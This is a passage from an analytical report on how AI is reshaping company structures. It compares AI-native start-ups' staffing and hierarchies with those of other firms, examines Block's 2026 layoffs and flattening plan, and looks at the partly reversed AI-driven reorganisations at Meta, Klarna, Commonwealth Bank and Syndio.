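|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 15 (38%) | 13 (43%) | +13%, or 5 percentage points | −15% |
| Entry-level workers | 11 (27%) | 7 (23%) | −15%, or 4 percentage points | −36% |
| Managers | 8 (20%) | 5 (17%) | −15%, or 3 percentage points | −36% |

One person can belong to two groups, since an engineer may also be a manager or a new graduate.

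Press reports have often mixed up shares and numbers. Burleigh (2026), in *AI start-ups are snubbing entry-level talent in favor of Silicon Valley men*, wrote that these firms employ around 15% fewer entry-level workers. But 15% is the fall in entry-level workers' share of staff, and in a firm that is also 25% smaller, their number falls by more than a third. *AI First companies*, a summary by the bank BNP Paribas Fortis, has the heading "more engineers, fewer managers", although the firm of 30 has two fewer engineers than the firm of 40. Most of the difference between the two firms is in other staff, including sales, operations, finance and administration.

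The shortage of junior staff is a little surprising, because experiments on single tasks have often found that AI helps the least experienced workers most. But a firm may not want to hire them if AI does the work they would have done. The share of senior staff is about 20% higher than at other start-ups, but they mostly do technical work rather than manage people.

The hierarchies are half a seniority level flatter on average, and BNP Paribas Fortis gives the median as three levels, against four in the comparison group. Some of this difference may arise because the firms are smaller. If one in ten start-up employees is at a particular senior level, a firm of eight has a 57% chance of employing at least one such person, and a firm of six has a 47% chance. Across several levels, such differences could add up to much of the half-level gap, even if nobody had tried to build a flatter firm.

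### AI for the staff and AI for the customer

Kim and Koning describe two ways AI could make a firm smaller. In the process channel, staff use AI to do their jobs, for example by writing code with Cursor or drafting emails with ChatGPT. In the product channel, the firm builds AI into what it sells, and customers get the work done without involving its staff.

A hypothetical design agency makes 600 presentations a month, and each takes a designer 7.5 hours. If a designer works 150 hours a month, the agency needs 30 designers, plus ten other staff. If AI tools cut the time per presentation to five hours, the agency needs only 20 designers and shrinks from 40 people to 30. A firm like Gamma, whose customers make their own presentations by giving instructions to its software, might also have 30 people. But if demand doubles, the agency needs 40 designers and grows to 50 people, while the software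 firm mostly needs more computing power.

Gamma has about 30 employees and serves millions of users. FazeShift, which collects payments for businesses, has ten. In *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped*, Meyer highlights another of the paper's examples, Legion Health, an AI psychiatry company with 28 employees. Intellect, a mental health company that relies on human therapists, has 446. Meyer thinks this comparison sums up the whole argument, but headcounts alone don't show how many patients each company treats or how ill they are.

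To test the process channel, Kim and Koning searched job advertisements for the names of AI tools. AI-native firms named them 2.6 times as often as other firms, but firms that named them were no smaller than firms that didn't, once the researchers allowed for other differences. Firms that built AI into their products had about ten fewer staff than similar firms that didn't. The gap was widest in service industries such as health care and media, where AI-native firms were about 70% smaller and had almost one fewer level of seniority.

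The evidence against the process channel is weaker than it looks, because many firms use ChatGPT every day without mentioning it in job advertisements, and such a crude measure would miss a modest effect. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) found such an effect in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, which studied 94,789 American start-ups founded before ChatGPT and estimated how much of each firm's work generative AI could do. Employment at fully exposed firms fell by 8% within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mainly among junior staff, and founders with a technical background cut the most. Firms that switched to selling AI products didn't explain the result.

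However, the 8% estimate is for a firm where AI could do everything. The typical start-up had an exposure of 31% and 11 employees. If the effect is proportional, it lost about 2.5% of its staff, or roughly a quarter of a person. This makes the two studies easier to reconcile. AI tools probably did make start-ups slightly smaller, but by much less than the difference in staffing between a company that sells therapy and one that sells software.

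That last comparison also shows a problem with the product channel. A tutoring company and an AI tutoring app may both count as education start-ups, but one is a service business and the other is a software business. Software businesses needed fewer people per customer long before generative AI, so part of the 70% gap may come from comparing different kinds of company. The tutoring company also can't use that gap to work out how to organise its existing tutors.

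### Why cutting staff doesn't copy the structure

An established firm can quickly cut its headcount to match these start-ups. Suppose the design agency dismisses ten of its 30 designers and changes nothing else. The remaining 20 can make only 400 of the 600 presentations ordered each month. If AI tools save them enough time, they can make all 600, but the firm is still an agency and will need to hire again when orders grow.

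To run with a team as small as Gamma's, the agency would have to sell a different product. It would need engineers to build the software and customers who want to make their own presentations, and it might lose the clients who pay for a designer's judgement. This is possible, but the agency would have to change its business before it could have the smaller team. Even if it removed its managers, it would still need someone to schedule and review its designers' work, which a software firm with no designers does not.

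Some established firms are closer to this than others. The dental software firm, for example, already sells software, and it might need fewer trainers if it built in an assistant that guided receptionists through each new feature. Before deciding how many trainers to keep, it could try the assistant in 20 clinics and count how often they still rang for help.

### Is a common pattern a template?

Antoine Buteau writes that the findings "dictate a structural shift" for founders, who he says must now recruit small teams of senior engineers. But Kim and Koning call the results correlational, and they compared AI-native firms only with other start-ups. A test of whether the flat structure itself helps would compare flat AI-native firms with more hierarchical ones that sell similar products.

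Even as a description, the pattern leaves out most of what a manager would need to copy. Two firms could each have 30 people, 13 engineers and three levels of seniority, but the founder could approve every release in one while any engineer can ship in the other. The averages also hide a lot of variation. Spataro, a Microsoft executive quoted in The Star's *Built to stay small* (2025), has noticed that AI-native firms tend to employ generalists who understand the whole business, which is hard to reconcile with the pattern of senior technical specialists.

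AI-native start-ups have unusual founders and staff. The firms cluster in Silicon Valley, and their employees are more likely to be men, to hold advanced degrees and to come from prestigious employers. Such people may need less supervision with or without AI, and there aren't enough of them for every firm to copy these start-ups. Some founders also simply dislike big companies. One told The Star that big companies resemble factory-farmed animals, which grow faster than they should.

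AI may also change who starts a firm. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2025) found 20% more start-up formation in industries highly exposed to generative AI than in less exposed ones, and a growing share of the new firms sold AI products. In China, *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that new firms had smaller founding teams and that the effects were especially strong among first-time entrepreneurs. Small new firms can lower the average size without any firm reorganising. If an industry has ten firms of 40 people and AI makes five new firms of ten people possible, the average drops to 30. Y Combinator chooses whom it admits, which limits this effect in the main sample but doesn't rule it out.

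According to MIT Sloan, start-ups now judge themselves more by recurring revenue per employee than by how many people they hire. Venture capital firms encourage this, and Emergence Capital argues for it in *The Small-Team Advantage*. A founder who expects investors to reward a small team has a reason not to hire, even if more people would improve the product.

This is a problem for the study's main measure of success, valuation. A valuation records what investors expect a firm to be worth, so if they already believe that small AI firms will succeed, their belief will make those firms look successful. HRD reports that AI firms in the PitchBook sample had valuations per employee 76% higher than other firms. Having 12% fewer staff would raise valuation per employee by only about 14%. If the figures cover the same firms, investors were also paying roughly 55% more for each company, which could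 reflect better prospects or enthusiasm for AI in general.

Revenue per employee can also mislead because a firm that replaces staff with computing still has to pay for the computing. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth*, cite figures from the investor Bessemer showing that the fastest-growing AI-native companies earned about $1.13 million in revenue per employee in their first year, but had a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the product) of only about 25%. That leaves around $280,000 per employee. The median public company selling software to businesses earns about $400,000 per employee and would have as much left with a gross margin of 71%, which is fairly ordinary for such companies. Gamma, which makes a profit, is an exception among the fast growers.

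Gupta and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that small teams can perform well. The more exposed start-ups in their study were 20% more likely to reach the top quarter for sales per employee. But those firms started with ordinary teams and then shrank, so this isn't evidence for the flat, engineer-heavy design in particular.

### What happens as the firms grow

The difference in size lasts for at least three years after firms leave Y Combinator, so AI firms hiring a few months later doesn't fully explain it. But the oldest firms in the sample were only about five years old when Revelio recorded their staff, and some had only just left the accelerator. Most companies at that age haven't yet had to run a large sales force, deal with regulators in several countries or replace their founders.

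Rike and Buchanan report that Lovable, a Swedish company whose software builds apps from written instructions, grew from 45 employees in July 2025 to 146 by March 2026, while its annual recurring revenue rose from $100 million to more than $400 million. Revenue per employee rose from about $2.2 million to $2.7 million, so the company kept its advantage as it grew. But it had also hired a head of sales, and it sells its most expensive plan only through salespeople, so it has started to build one of the departments that AI-native firms supposedly do without.

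Teo (2026) warns in *AI-native companies are testing a leaner model of scale* that lean firms can run short of capacity and that mistakes cost more as transactions increase, even though Teo runs an AI shopping company and has reason to be optimistic. If one engineer resigned, a ten-person firm like FazeShift would lose a tenth of its staff and perhaps the only person who understands part of its system, a risk that a single month's headcount doesn't show.

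The staff records are also almost two years old, so they predate practical AI agents. The finding most likely to have changed is that AI tools for staff don't predict a smaller firm. If two engineers with agents can now do what ten did, the process channel may have become much stronger, and established firms could gain more from it without changing what they sell. Kim and Koning could check by repeating the comparison using staff records from 2026 and, preferably, a better measure of AI use than job advertisements.

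## Block: cutting nearly half the staff and removing layers

Most AI-native start-ups have always been small, but Block grew first and then tried to become small. It owns Square, which processes payments for shops and restaurants, and Cash App, which people use to send, spend and borrow money. Block (2026) announced in a letter to shareholders on 26 February 2026 that it would go "from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000".

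Jack Dorsey, who runs Block, gave AI as the reason for the cuts, saying that a much smaller team using the company's own AI tools could do more and better work. *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the shares rose from $54.53 before the announcement to nearly $69 that evening. Investors liked the news, but they hadn't yet seen how the smaller company would perform. Block also published strong quarterly results that day, so the cuts may not explain the whole rise.

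### How Block arrived at 6,000

Dorsey describes the decision in Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, a podcast interview with him and Roelof Botha, who sits on Block's board. In December 2025, AI models became much better at working with large, old codebases like Block's. His senior team tried the models over the holidays, and in January he asked the team whether they would build the company the same way if they were starting now, and everyone said no.

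Block then estimated the smallest number of people it needed to keep its services running, satisfy regulators, and meet its growth targets while rebuilding around AI. It went from exploring the idea to carrying it out in less than three weeks. So it set its headcount before it had worked out how the remaining staff would be organised.

Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operating chief, calls the change "a two-year journey" in Estrada (2026), *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*. Both accounts can be true, because Block had been building AI tools since 2024. But Fortune (2026) reported on a woman who lost her job only weeks after joining Block to build AI. Managers who had long known what the company would look like would probably not have hired her.

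Dorsey says Block kept some extra staff in case it made mistakes, "which we did". This would fit reports that the company rehired some people in March, but he didn't say how many of the cuts were mistakes.

Ahuja said Block made one large cut because the alternative was a series of smaller ones, each of which would force it to rearrange its work again. Dorsey thought that losing 10% or 20% of the staff every year would be "soul-crushing". He also thought Block could treat people more generously if he acted before competitors forced him to. Staff who left got 20 weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, six months of health cover and $5,000.

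The point about morale is good, because people who expect to be next may spend their time looking for another job. But Block's staff had already been through repeated rounds of layoffs. The Block's *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* (2026) lists about 1,000 job losses in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Published less than three weeks before the big cut, it also reported that hundreds of people had heard they might lose their jobs in annual reviews. And one large cut only prevents later ones if the company correctly guesses how many people it will need.

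### What Dorsey wants instead of a hierarchy

Dorsey and Botha published *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* in March, about a month after the layoffs. They trace the modern hierarchy to the Roman army, which grouped soldiers into units of 8, 80, 480 and about 5,000. These sizes don't quite fit their limit of eight people per leader, since a centurion had ten groups of eight under him and a legion had ten cohorts.

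Their plan depends on AI models of the company and of its customers. Software uses these models to combine Block's basic services, such as lending and payroll, into offers for particular customers. If a restaurant is approaching its usual quiet season, the software might offer it a small loan before the owner asks. If the software needs a service that Block lacks, the missing service goes on the list of things to build, which product managers used to write.

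Staff have one of three roles:

- **individual contributors** build and run the services, and get their context from the company model instead of a manager
- **directly responsible individuals** each own a problem, such as why a certain group of merchants is leaving, perhaps for 90 days, and can draw people from several teams to solve it
- **player-coaches** still write code or design products themselves, and also help the people around them improve

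People would still make the important decisions. When the podcast's host suggested that AI would make most of them, both men disagreed. Botha said that management sets the goals and AI helps to communicate them. But the essay doesn't explain who decides when two people with urgent problems want the same engineers. In an ordinary hierarchy, their shared boss would decide.

The company model also depends on what people write down. In *Who's Driving the AI-Native Organization?*, the engineering manager Austin Xu agrees with Dorsey's argument about relaying information, but he found that the full picture doesn't exist unless staff deliberately record their plans and decisions. He also found it easy to build an agent that handled 60% of routine operational work but far harder to reach 90%, because the remaining cases were unusual. Staff who know that an AI will summarise their messages for the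 chief executive may become more careful about admitting problems.

### How much flatter is Block?

On the podcast, recorded after the cut, Dorsey said the longest chain between himself and any employee was "probably five" people. He also said Block had already capped its layers at "me plus four" before the cut. These figures are rough, but they provide no evidence that dismissing 4,000 people made the company flatter. Individual contributors still reported to player-coaches, though Dorsey hoped to eventually make coaching an assignment with no reporting line.

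His target for the end of 2026 was two or three people between himself and anyone else. If every manager has the same number of direct reports, a company of 6,000 needs about 8.5 per manager with three people in between, or about 18 with two. Both are above the essay's limit of eight, so the plan works only if AI takes over much of what managers do.

In Dorsey's ideal version, all 6,000 people report directly to him, which he admitted sounds "somewhat ridiculous". The podcast's host, Brian Halligan, had tried something milder at HubSpot, the software company he co-founded, where he abolished organisation charts and job titles. Staff hated it, and he restored the charts and titles after about nine months. He thinks the experiment failed because HubSpot lacked an AI system to help people make decisions. He may be right, but nobody has repeated the experiment with one.

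### What happened after the cut

Block reported the first results in May, in its *Form 8-K* (2026). By early April, an AI tool called Builderbot was making 15% of the changes to Block's live code, with a person only giving final approval. Code changes per engineer had risen more than 2.5-fold since January.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because it is measured per engineer, and Block had fewer engineers. If their number fell by 40%, as the whole workforce did, total code changes rose by only about 50% (2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5). More changes also don't necessarily mean better products.

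Block also reported that incidents after a code change fell by more than 70% from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. Most of that improvement must have come before the cut, which Block announced with only about five weeks of the quarter left. But the rate kept improving in the next two months, so the cut doesn't seem to have made the software less reliable straight away.

Profits kept growing too. The table shows growth in gross profit, Block's preferred measure, which is revenue minus the direct costs of providing the service.

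| Quarter | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 14% |
| July–September 2025 | 18% |
| October–December 2025 | 24% |
| January–March 2026 (cut announced in February) | 27% |
| April–June 2026 | 25% |
| July–September 2026 | 22% |

The second-quarter figure was $3.17 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Block shares slip despite second-quarter beat and raised 2026 guidance* (2026). Net profit that quarter fell from $538 million to $89 million, according to RTTNews' *Block Inc. Q2 Profit Falls* (2026), although adjusted earnings, which leave out some costs, rose.

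In August Dorsey said that other businesses could replicate his strategy (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). He had been more cautious on the podcast, where he resisted the phrase "Dorsey playbook" and Botha said "we don't have it all figured out". Another good quarter at Block couldn't show that the strategy works elsewhere.

Block had begun to give AI agents a formal place in the company by then. In July it released Buzz, a workplace chat system in which each agent has its own account and permissions (PYMNTS, *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees*, 2026). In October Ahuja predicted that companies would start to list agents in their organisation charts. *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes her as saying that agents "need to be developed over time", much like people.

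Block now has a commercial interest in these ideas. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) reports that Block has launched Builderlab, a Buzz-based product for other companies. Builderlab might attract more customers if more firms want to reorganise as Block did.

### More cuts in November

Block reported third-quarter gross profit of $3.24 billion on 3 November and raised its forecast for the year. The next day it told more employees that they would lose their jobs. *Twitter Co-Founder Jack Dorsey Said Repeat Layoffs Would Hurt Trust* (Lacy J, 2026) relays Business Insider's account of the internal message, which covered customer operations, risk operations and training content. The message mentioned fewer roles, new reporting lines and better tools for routine tasks, but not AI by name. Block declined to comment, and the number of people affected isn't public.

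In February Dorsey had written that repeated rounds of cuts destroy morale, focus and trust. Avoiding them was one of the main arguments for the big cut, but the remaining staff still faced another round in November. If that round was small, it may do little damage, and most large companies cut some jobs every year.

The later package is also less generous in some ways. It offers at least seven weeks' pay plus a week for each year of service, and three months of health cover instead of six. Staff who sign an agreement can also receive pay for 90 days without working, so the total may not be much lower than in February.

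### Do good results mean a good structure?

The cut has saved money. Lacy J reports that it had cost Block $495 million by September and that the company expects to save $800 million to $900 million a year, so the savings should cover the cost in about seven months. Any company that dismissed 4,000 people and kept its customers would save a lot, whatever its structure.

Some of those people may have been surplus before AI arrived. Block had 13,000 employees in late 2023, when Dorsey wrote that the company had grown much faster than its business. He accepts that Block hired too many people during the pandemic, but says blaming the 2026 cut on this alone "misses all the complexity", because the company had also expanded into lending and banking.

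Ahuja's reply to the same criticism is that gross profit per employee rose from about $500,000 in 2019 to $1 million in 2025, and would reach about $2 million in 2026. However, most of the last doubling comes from having fewer employees. Block was then aiming for about $12.2 billion in gross profit, which is $1.2 million per person with 10,000 employees and $2 million with 6,000. A company that had simply employed too many people would see the same increase after letting them go.

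An earlier reorganisation may also have contributed to Block's progress. Square and Cash App used to be run almost as separate companies, each with its own chief executive. In 2024 Block combined them into a functional structure, in which, for example, engineers from both businesses belong to one engineering department. At an investor event in November 2025, Block (2025) called this change "a key driver" of its progress. So structure may well have helped Block, but companies could carry out this kind of ordinary reorganisation long before AI.

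The growth figures are also hard to credit to the cut. Growth in gross profit had been speeding up for three quarters before it and has slowed since, so the table contains no visible benefit from the new organisation. The slowdown doesn't show that the cut did harm, because each later quarter is compared with a stronger one a year earlier.

A comparison within Block suggests that lending explains the growth better than the staff cut does. In the first quarter of 2026, gross profit rose 38% at Cash App but only 9% at Square, although both went through the same cut. Much of the difference came from lending. The volume of new loans through Cash App Borrow, which offers short-term consumer loans, grew 175%.

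The third quarter was similar. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) credits a 92% rise in adjusted operating income, to $923 million, almost entirely to lending. That probably overstates lending's role, because a quarter of the expected annual savings would be $200 million to $225 million, about half of the $440 million increase. But lending and a smaller payroll could together explain the rise without any contribution from a flatter hierarchy.

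Lending has grown fast, but losses on transactions, loans and other consumer debts also rose by 65.6% in the third quarter, to $602 million, according to 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026). The staff cut isn't necessarily to blame, since a company that lends more usually loses more.

No comparison firm is available to settle any of this. A useful one would be a payments company with a similar lending business that kept its staff and its layers, but even a close match would differ from Block in other ways. Block could learn more by moving some of its product teams to two layers before the others and tracking delays, faults and resignations in both groups for a year.

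It has also had little time. Block says the February restructuring ended in the second quarter, so it has reported only one full quarter since then, the third. Dorsey was still planning to remove layers when he described the design. Some possible damage would take longer to appear. A loan can go bad months after Block makes it, and a team may not notice that it has lost the only person who understood an old system until that system fails.

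## Reorganisations that were partly undone: Meta, Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Syndio

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, rearranged thousands of staff around AI in spring 2026. Trouble showed within weeks, and by June the company had begun to undo parts of the change. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later firm Klarna and the pay-setting software maker Syndio each reversed some of their AI-related cuts.

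A reversal shows that something went wrong, but the new structure isn't always the cause. The AI may have done less than the firm expected. The firm may have lost coordination between people, or knowledge that nobody had written down. Or the changes may have driven out staff the firm meant to keep.

### Meta copies the start-ups

Meta had removed managers before. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta was asking many managers and directors to become individual contributors or leave, which the company internally called "flattening". Meta also cut about 25% of its staff in 2022 and 2023. But by 2025 it had hired enough people to return to its 2022 size, according to Gergely's newsletter post for software engineers, *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*.

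The 2026 plan went further. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on internal documents, traces it to a January retreat at the chief executive's compound in Hawaii. Under Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation, AI would take over much of the daily work and small groups of staff would oversee it. Executives considered cutting some teams by as much as 60%, in two rounds, in May and November.

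Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a summary of the same investigation, reports that Meta executives had visited AI start-ups in Asia and admired how they were organised. Meta wanted to replace teams of 10 to 20 specialists with "pods" of three to five people, all with the title of builder. One unit head would manage 30 to 50 people, with no middle managers. At least 11 units had adopted pods by June.

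So Meta assumed that a company of about 75,000 people could copy the start-ups' structure, and that AI agents would soon be good enough to make up for the missing staff. Gergely points out that the start-ups had stayed small by growing slowly, while Meta was trying to shrink its teams within a year.

Meta also set up an Applied AI division, which trains AI models and helps put them into the company's products. *Meta’s new AI team has 50 engineers per boss* (Zillman, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that each manager in the division would have 50 direct reports. A manager who did nothing else in a 40-hour week would have 48 minutes for each person. André Spicer, who studies organisations at Bayes Business School in London, predicted that the arrangement would "end in tragedy".

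On the night of 19 May, hours before the first round of cuts, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round. The next day Meta dismissed about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026) reports that the cuts hit managers hardest and that Meta also decided not to fill 6,000 open positions. *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (NPR, 2026) adds that another 7,000 employees were moving to AI teams.

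Most of those 7,000 seem to have gone to Applied AI. The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026) reports that Meta sent roughly 6,500 engineers and product managers there, and that most of them learned of the move from a surprise email. Their new job was to write coding puzzles and other problems that Meta's models couldn't yet solve.

Six weeks later, Meta told them in a memo that they could choose whether to stay. It also proposed capping managers at about 20 direct reports instead of 50, according to Tech Brew's *Meta’s move-fast-and-break-morale era*. In September, the company asked some individual contributors in Applied AI whether they would like to become managers again. Tronco takes this from a Business Insider story with four unnamed sources and says the move was voluntary.

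The table shows how many managers a division with 7,000 individual contributors would need at different spans. It counts only the contributors' direct managers.

| Span of control | Where the figure comes from | Managers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | the best team size, according to research Spicer cites | 1,000 |
| 12 | US average in 2025, from a Gallup report | about 580 |
| 20 | the cap Meta proposed in June | 350 |
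| 25 | the usual upper limit | 280 |
| 50 | the original plan for Applied AI | 140 |

Cutting the span from 50 to 20 therefore takes about 210 more managers, or somewhat fewer if many engineers had left by then. The September request may have resulted from the June cap rather than from a second change of mind.

### Klarna counts conversations

In February 2024 Klarna announced that its customer service chatbot had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of all customer service chats, and done the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profits that year, according to Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), a Chinese article about employers who regretted their AI layoffs.

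The plan assumed that a chatbot could replace 700 people if it handled as many conversations as they did. But 2.3 million conversations a month is about 3,300 for each of 700 agents, or more than 150 every working day. People could keep up that pace only if most enquiries were short or each agent handled several chats at once. In Garicano's terms, the chatbot had probably taken the easiest problems, and the remaining third of the chats may have contained most of the difficult ones.

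In 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had relied too heavily on the chatbot to cut costs, according to Bussewitz's Associated Press article *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (2026). Softjourn's *Tech's Layoff Reflex Is Backfiring* quotes him as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". The chatbot was a success by the measures Klarna had announced, but these didn't include the customers who got a poor answer and gave up.

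Klarna started recruiting people again, but on different terms. The new agents work remotely and log in when there is demand, like drivers for a ride-hailing app, and Klarna hoped to attract students and people in remote areas. The chatbot still does the work it can do. Klarna has changed its structure twice, first by moving work from people to software and then by replacing some fixed jobs with a pool of on-demand workers. This makes it easier for Klarna to change course again, but the agents bear more of the risk.

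In late October 2026, Bussewitz still counted Klarna among the companies that had gone back to using people. It remains unclear how many human agents Klarna now uses, or whether the new arrangement has restored quality.

### Commonwealth Bank miscounts its calls

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot was handling simple calls. *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025) puts the whole plan at 90 jobs. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

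Even if that was right, it doesn't seem enough to have made 45 people redundant. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, which is a week's work for nine people. To keep 45 people busy for a 38-hour week, each call would have to last about 51 minutes. The bank may have counted other savings as well, but it soon stopped defending the figure.

Staff told their union that calls were in fact increasing. The bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the 45 job cuts. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank's admission that "the roles were not redundant". The employees could keep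 their jobs, look for another at the bank or leave.

The bot may have helped even though calls rose, because they might have risen even more without it. But the bank misjudged how many calls people would still have to answer, and therefore how many staff it needed. The problem was worse than the headcount suggests because team leaders were answering calls too. Team leaders who are on the phone have less time to supervise, so they can manage fewer people just as everyone gets busier.

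One of the 45 was Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked at the bank for 25 years. The bank would have lost an employee who, according to Huxiu, had spent her last few years there helping to train its chatbot by answering the questions it couldn't and writing down the correct answers.

Commonwealth Bank is the clearest of the four cases because it based its decision on a number that its own staff could check. The union had an interest in making the bank look foolish, but the bank's apology supports the main point.

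### Syndio loses the people it meant to keep

Syndio's chief executive, Maria Colacurcio, gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong there in *We laid him off. Then we hired him back* (Colacurcio, 2026). In May 2026 the company cut some jobs as it turned from consultancy to AI software. It also gave some of the remaining staff more responsibility and a quota. Colacurcio assumed they would stay, because other jobs were scarce and they could now earn more.

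Several of them resigned within a few months. Syndio had also dismissed Jonathan Vidales, a labour economist with five years at the company. In August he applied for a newly opened role, and Syndio rehired him. He told Colacurcio that he had found the restructuring announcement still in his inbox and that it struck him as impersonal.

Colacurcio doesn't think the reorganisation was a mistake, because the business had changed and needed different roles. But she regrets that Syndio acted before it understood whether its employees' existing skills could adapt. The story is about one company and mostly one employee, and it contains no evidence on how well the AI worked. The new quotas may have contributed as much as the job cuts to people leaving, since someone who joined to analyse pay data may not want a target to hit, even in a secure job.

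### What went wrong at each firm

The three causes lead to different conclusions about structure. If the AI falls short, the same structure might work with next year's models. If the firm has lost coordination or unwritten knowledge that the structure needed, better models will help only if they can replace what was lost. If people leave because of how the firm made the change, the structure may never have been properly tested.

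At Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank, the AI replaced less of people's work than managers had expected. At Syndio, the changes drove people out. Meta seems to have had the same problems as the other three companies.

Code changes to Meta's internal platforms rose 220% from a year earlier, but changes that reached the company's users rose only 36%, according to Politis. This looks like the same bottleneck that the dental software firm had.

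A 36% rise is much less than Meta's most drastic scenarios needed. If each person delivered 36% more, a team could be about 26% smaller and still deliver as much as before. A team that was 60% smaller would need each remaining person to deliver 2.5 times as much. Counting changes is a crude measure, as it was at Block, but the gap is large. In July Zuckerberg told staff that agents hadn't "accelerated" as fast as he had expected.

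Meta also appears to have lost knowledge of its own systems. Gergely spoke to teams whose key engineers had moved to AI training, taking critical knowledge with them. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40% from a year earlier, and the total time staff spent resolving them rose by 70%, so the average incident took about 21% more staff time to resolve (1.7 ÷ 1.4 = 1.21). The loss of people who understood the systems could explain this, but so could more serious incidents or AI-written code that is hard to follow. Some of the rise may also have come before the May cuts.

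Small pods can also cause problems unrelated to how good the AI is. Gergely thinks a healthy on-call rota, in which engineers take turns to respond to emergencies, needs at least six people. In a pod of four, each engineer would be on call every fourth week, and more often when someone was ill or on holiday.

Very wide spans of control have a similar weakness. Spicer warns that "the loudest people or the problem cases" take up most of a manager's limited attention, and that large flat teams tend to develop an unofficial hierarchy. The shoe retailer Zappos abolished managers in 2015 and later brought them back. Spicer does think AI might ease some of these problems by allocating tasks and advising staff.

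Meta also upset the people who stayed. The share of favourable answers in its staff survey fell from 74% to 55%. Many employees were angry about software that recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents, because they thought they were training their own replacements. Gergely describes a wave of resignations after the cuts and argues that large layoffs tend to drive away the best people, who can most easily find other jobs.

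Tech Brew reported that Meta's chief technology officer admitted the company had done an "atrocious job" of introducing the changes, but that Meta largely stood by the changes themselves. Blaming the announcement is convenient for executives because the structure they chose could still be right. But Meta also proposed to cut the maximum span by more than half, which suggests that its executives doubted the structure too.

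Nobody outside Meta can say how much each cause contributed. When Zuckerberg dropped the November round, staff were in revolt, the agents were disappointing and some investors were questioning the cost of AI. Reuters couldn't establish which of these changed his mind. Meta's troubles also don't prove that the start-ups' structure is wrong for a large company, because Meta copied it while dismissing a tenth of its staff and moving thousands of others into jobs they hadn't asked for.

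### Are these failures or corrections?

A more favourable reading is that firms can't get a new structure right at the first attempt, so partial reversals are an ordinary part of changing, and what matters is how much stayed in place. Meta didn't restore the 8,000 jobs, and a span of 20 is still well above the American average of 12. Klarna kept its chatbot, the Commonwealth Bank reversed the job cuts but didn't withdraw the voice bot, and Syndio is still an AI software company.

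Meta told Reuters that "we didn't move forward with every scenario from the exercise", that nobody had assumed it would, and that it never intended to cut 60% of its whole workforce. Companies do plan for extreme scenarios that they never carry out, but the November round was more than a scenario, because internal documents gave it a date and a human resources executive had projected that the restructuring would match or exceed the earlier 25% cut.

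The reading fits Klarna best. Its managers tried one arrangement, decided that quality had suffered and moved to another that differed from both the chatbot alone and the old call centre. The reading fits the Commonwealth Bank worst, because a firm that corrects itself normally checks its own results, and here the union had to go to a tribunal before the bank changed its decision.

Meta is somewhere in between. It tried pods before the cuts, but Gergely dates that experiment to February, and executives had started on the plan in January. A company that expected to learn from the first round would have waited for its results before planning the second. But Meta did cancel the second round, and it changed the span of control in Applied AI within months, faster than many large companies would have.

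Firms can also correct an organisation chart more easily than they can undo the effects on staff. The Commonwealth Bank's staff got their jobs back, but their union's national secretary says in The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* that they had spent weeks not knowing whether they could pay their bills. Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company in July, alleging that its use of AI and activity data unfairly targeted people on medical or family leave.

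These four cases can't show how often AI reorganisations go wrong. Reporters are more likely to write about a company that changes its mind than about one that cuts jobs and carries on as planned. But companies can refill jobs quietly, and surveys suggest many do. Bussewitz says it is hard to know how common such reversals are.

These reorganisations may also be too recent to show which changes will last. Spicer told Zillman that companies removed many middle managers when offices adopted computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but that the number grew again as companies became more complex. If AI follows the same course, even a structure that works well for a few years could be temporary.

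In July Zuckerberg predicted that agents would improve within three to six months, or by January 2027 at the latest. If they do, Meta could try a span of 50 again in a few units whose staff volunteer. Better agents and willing staff would rule out two of the three explanations, so if the managers still couldn't cope, the span itself would be the likely cause.

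## Cut, hire or wait: deciding on staff before the structure is known

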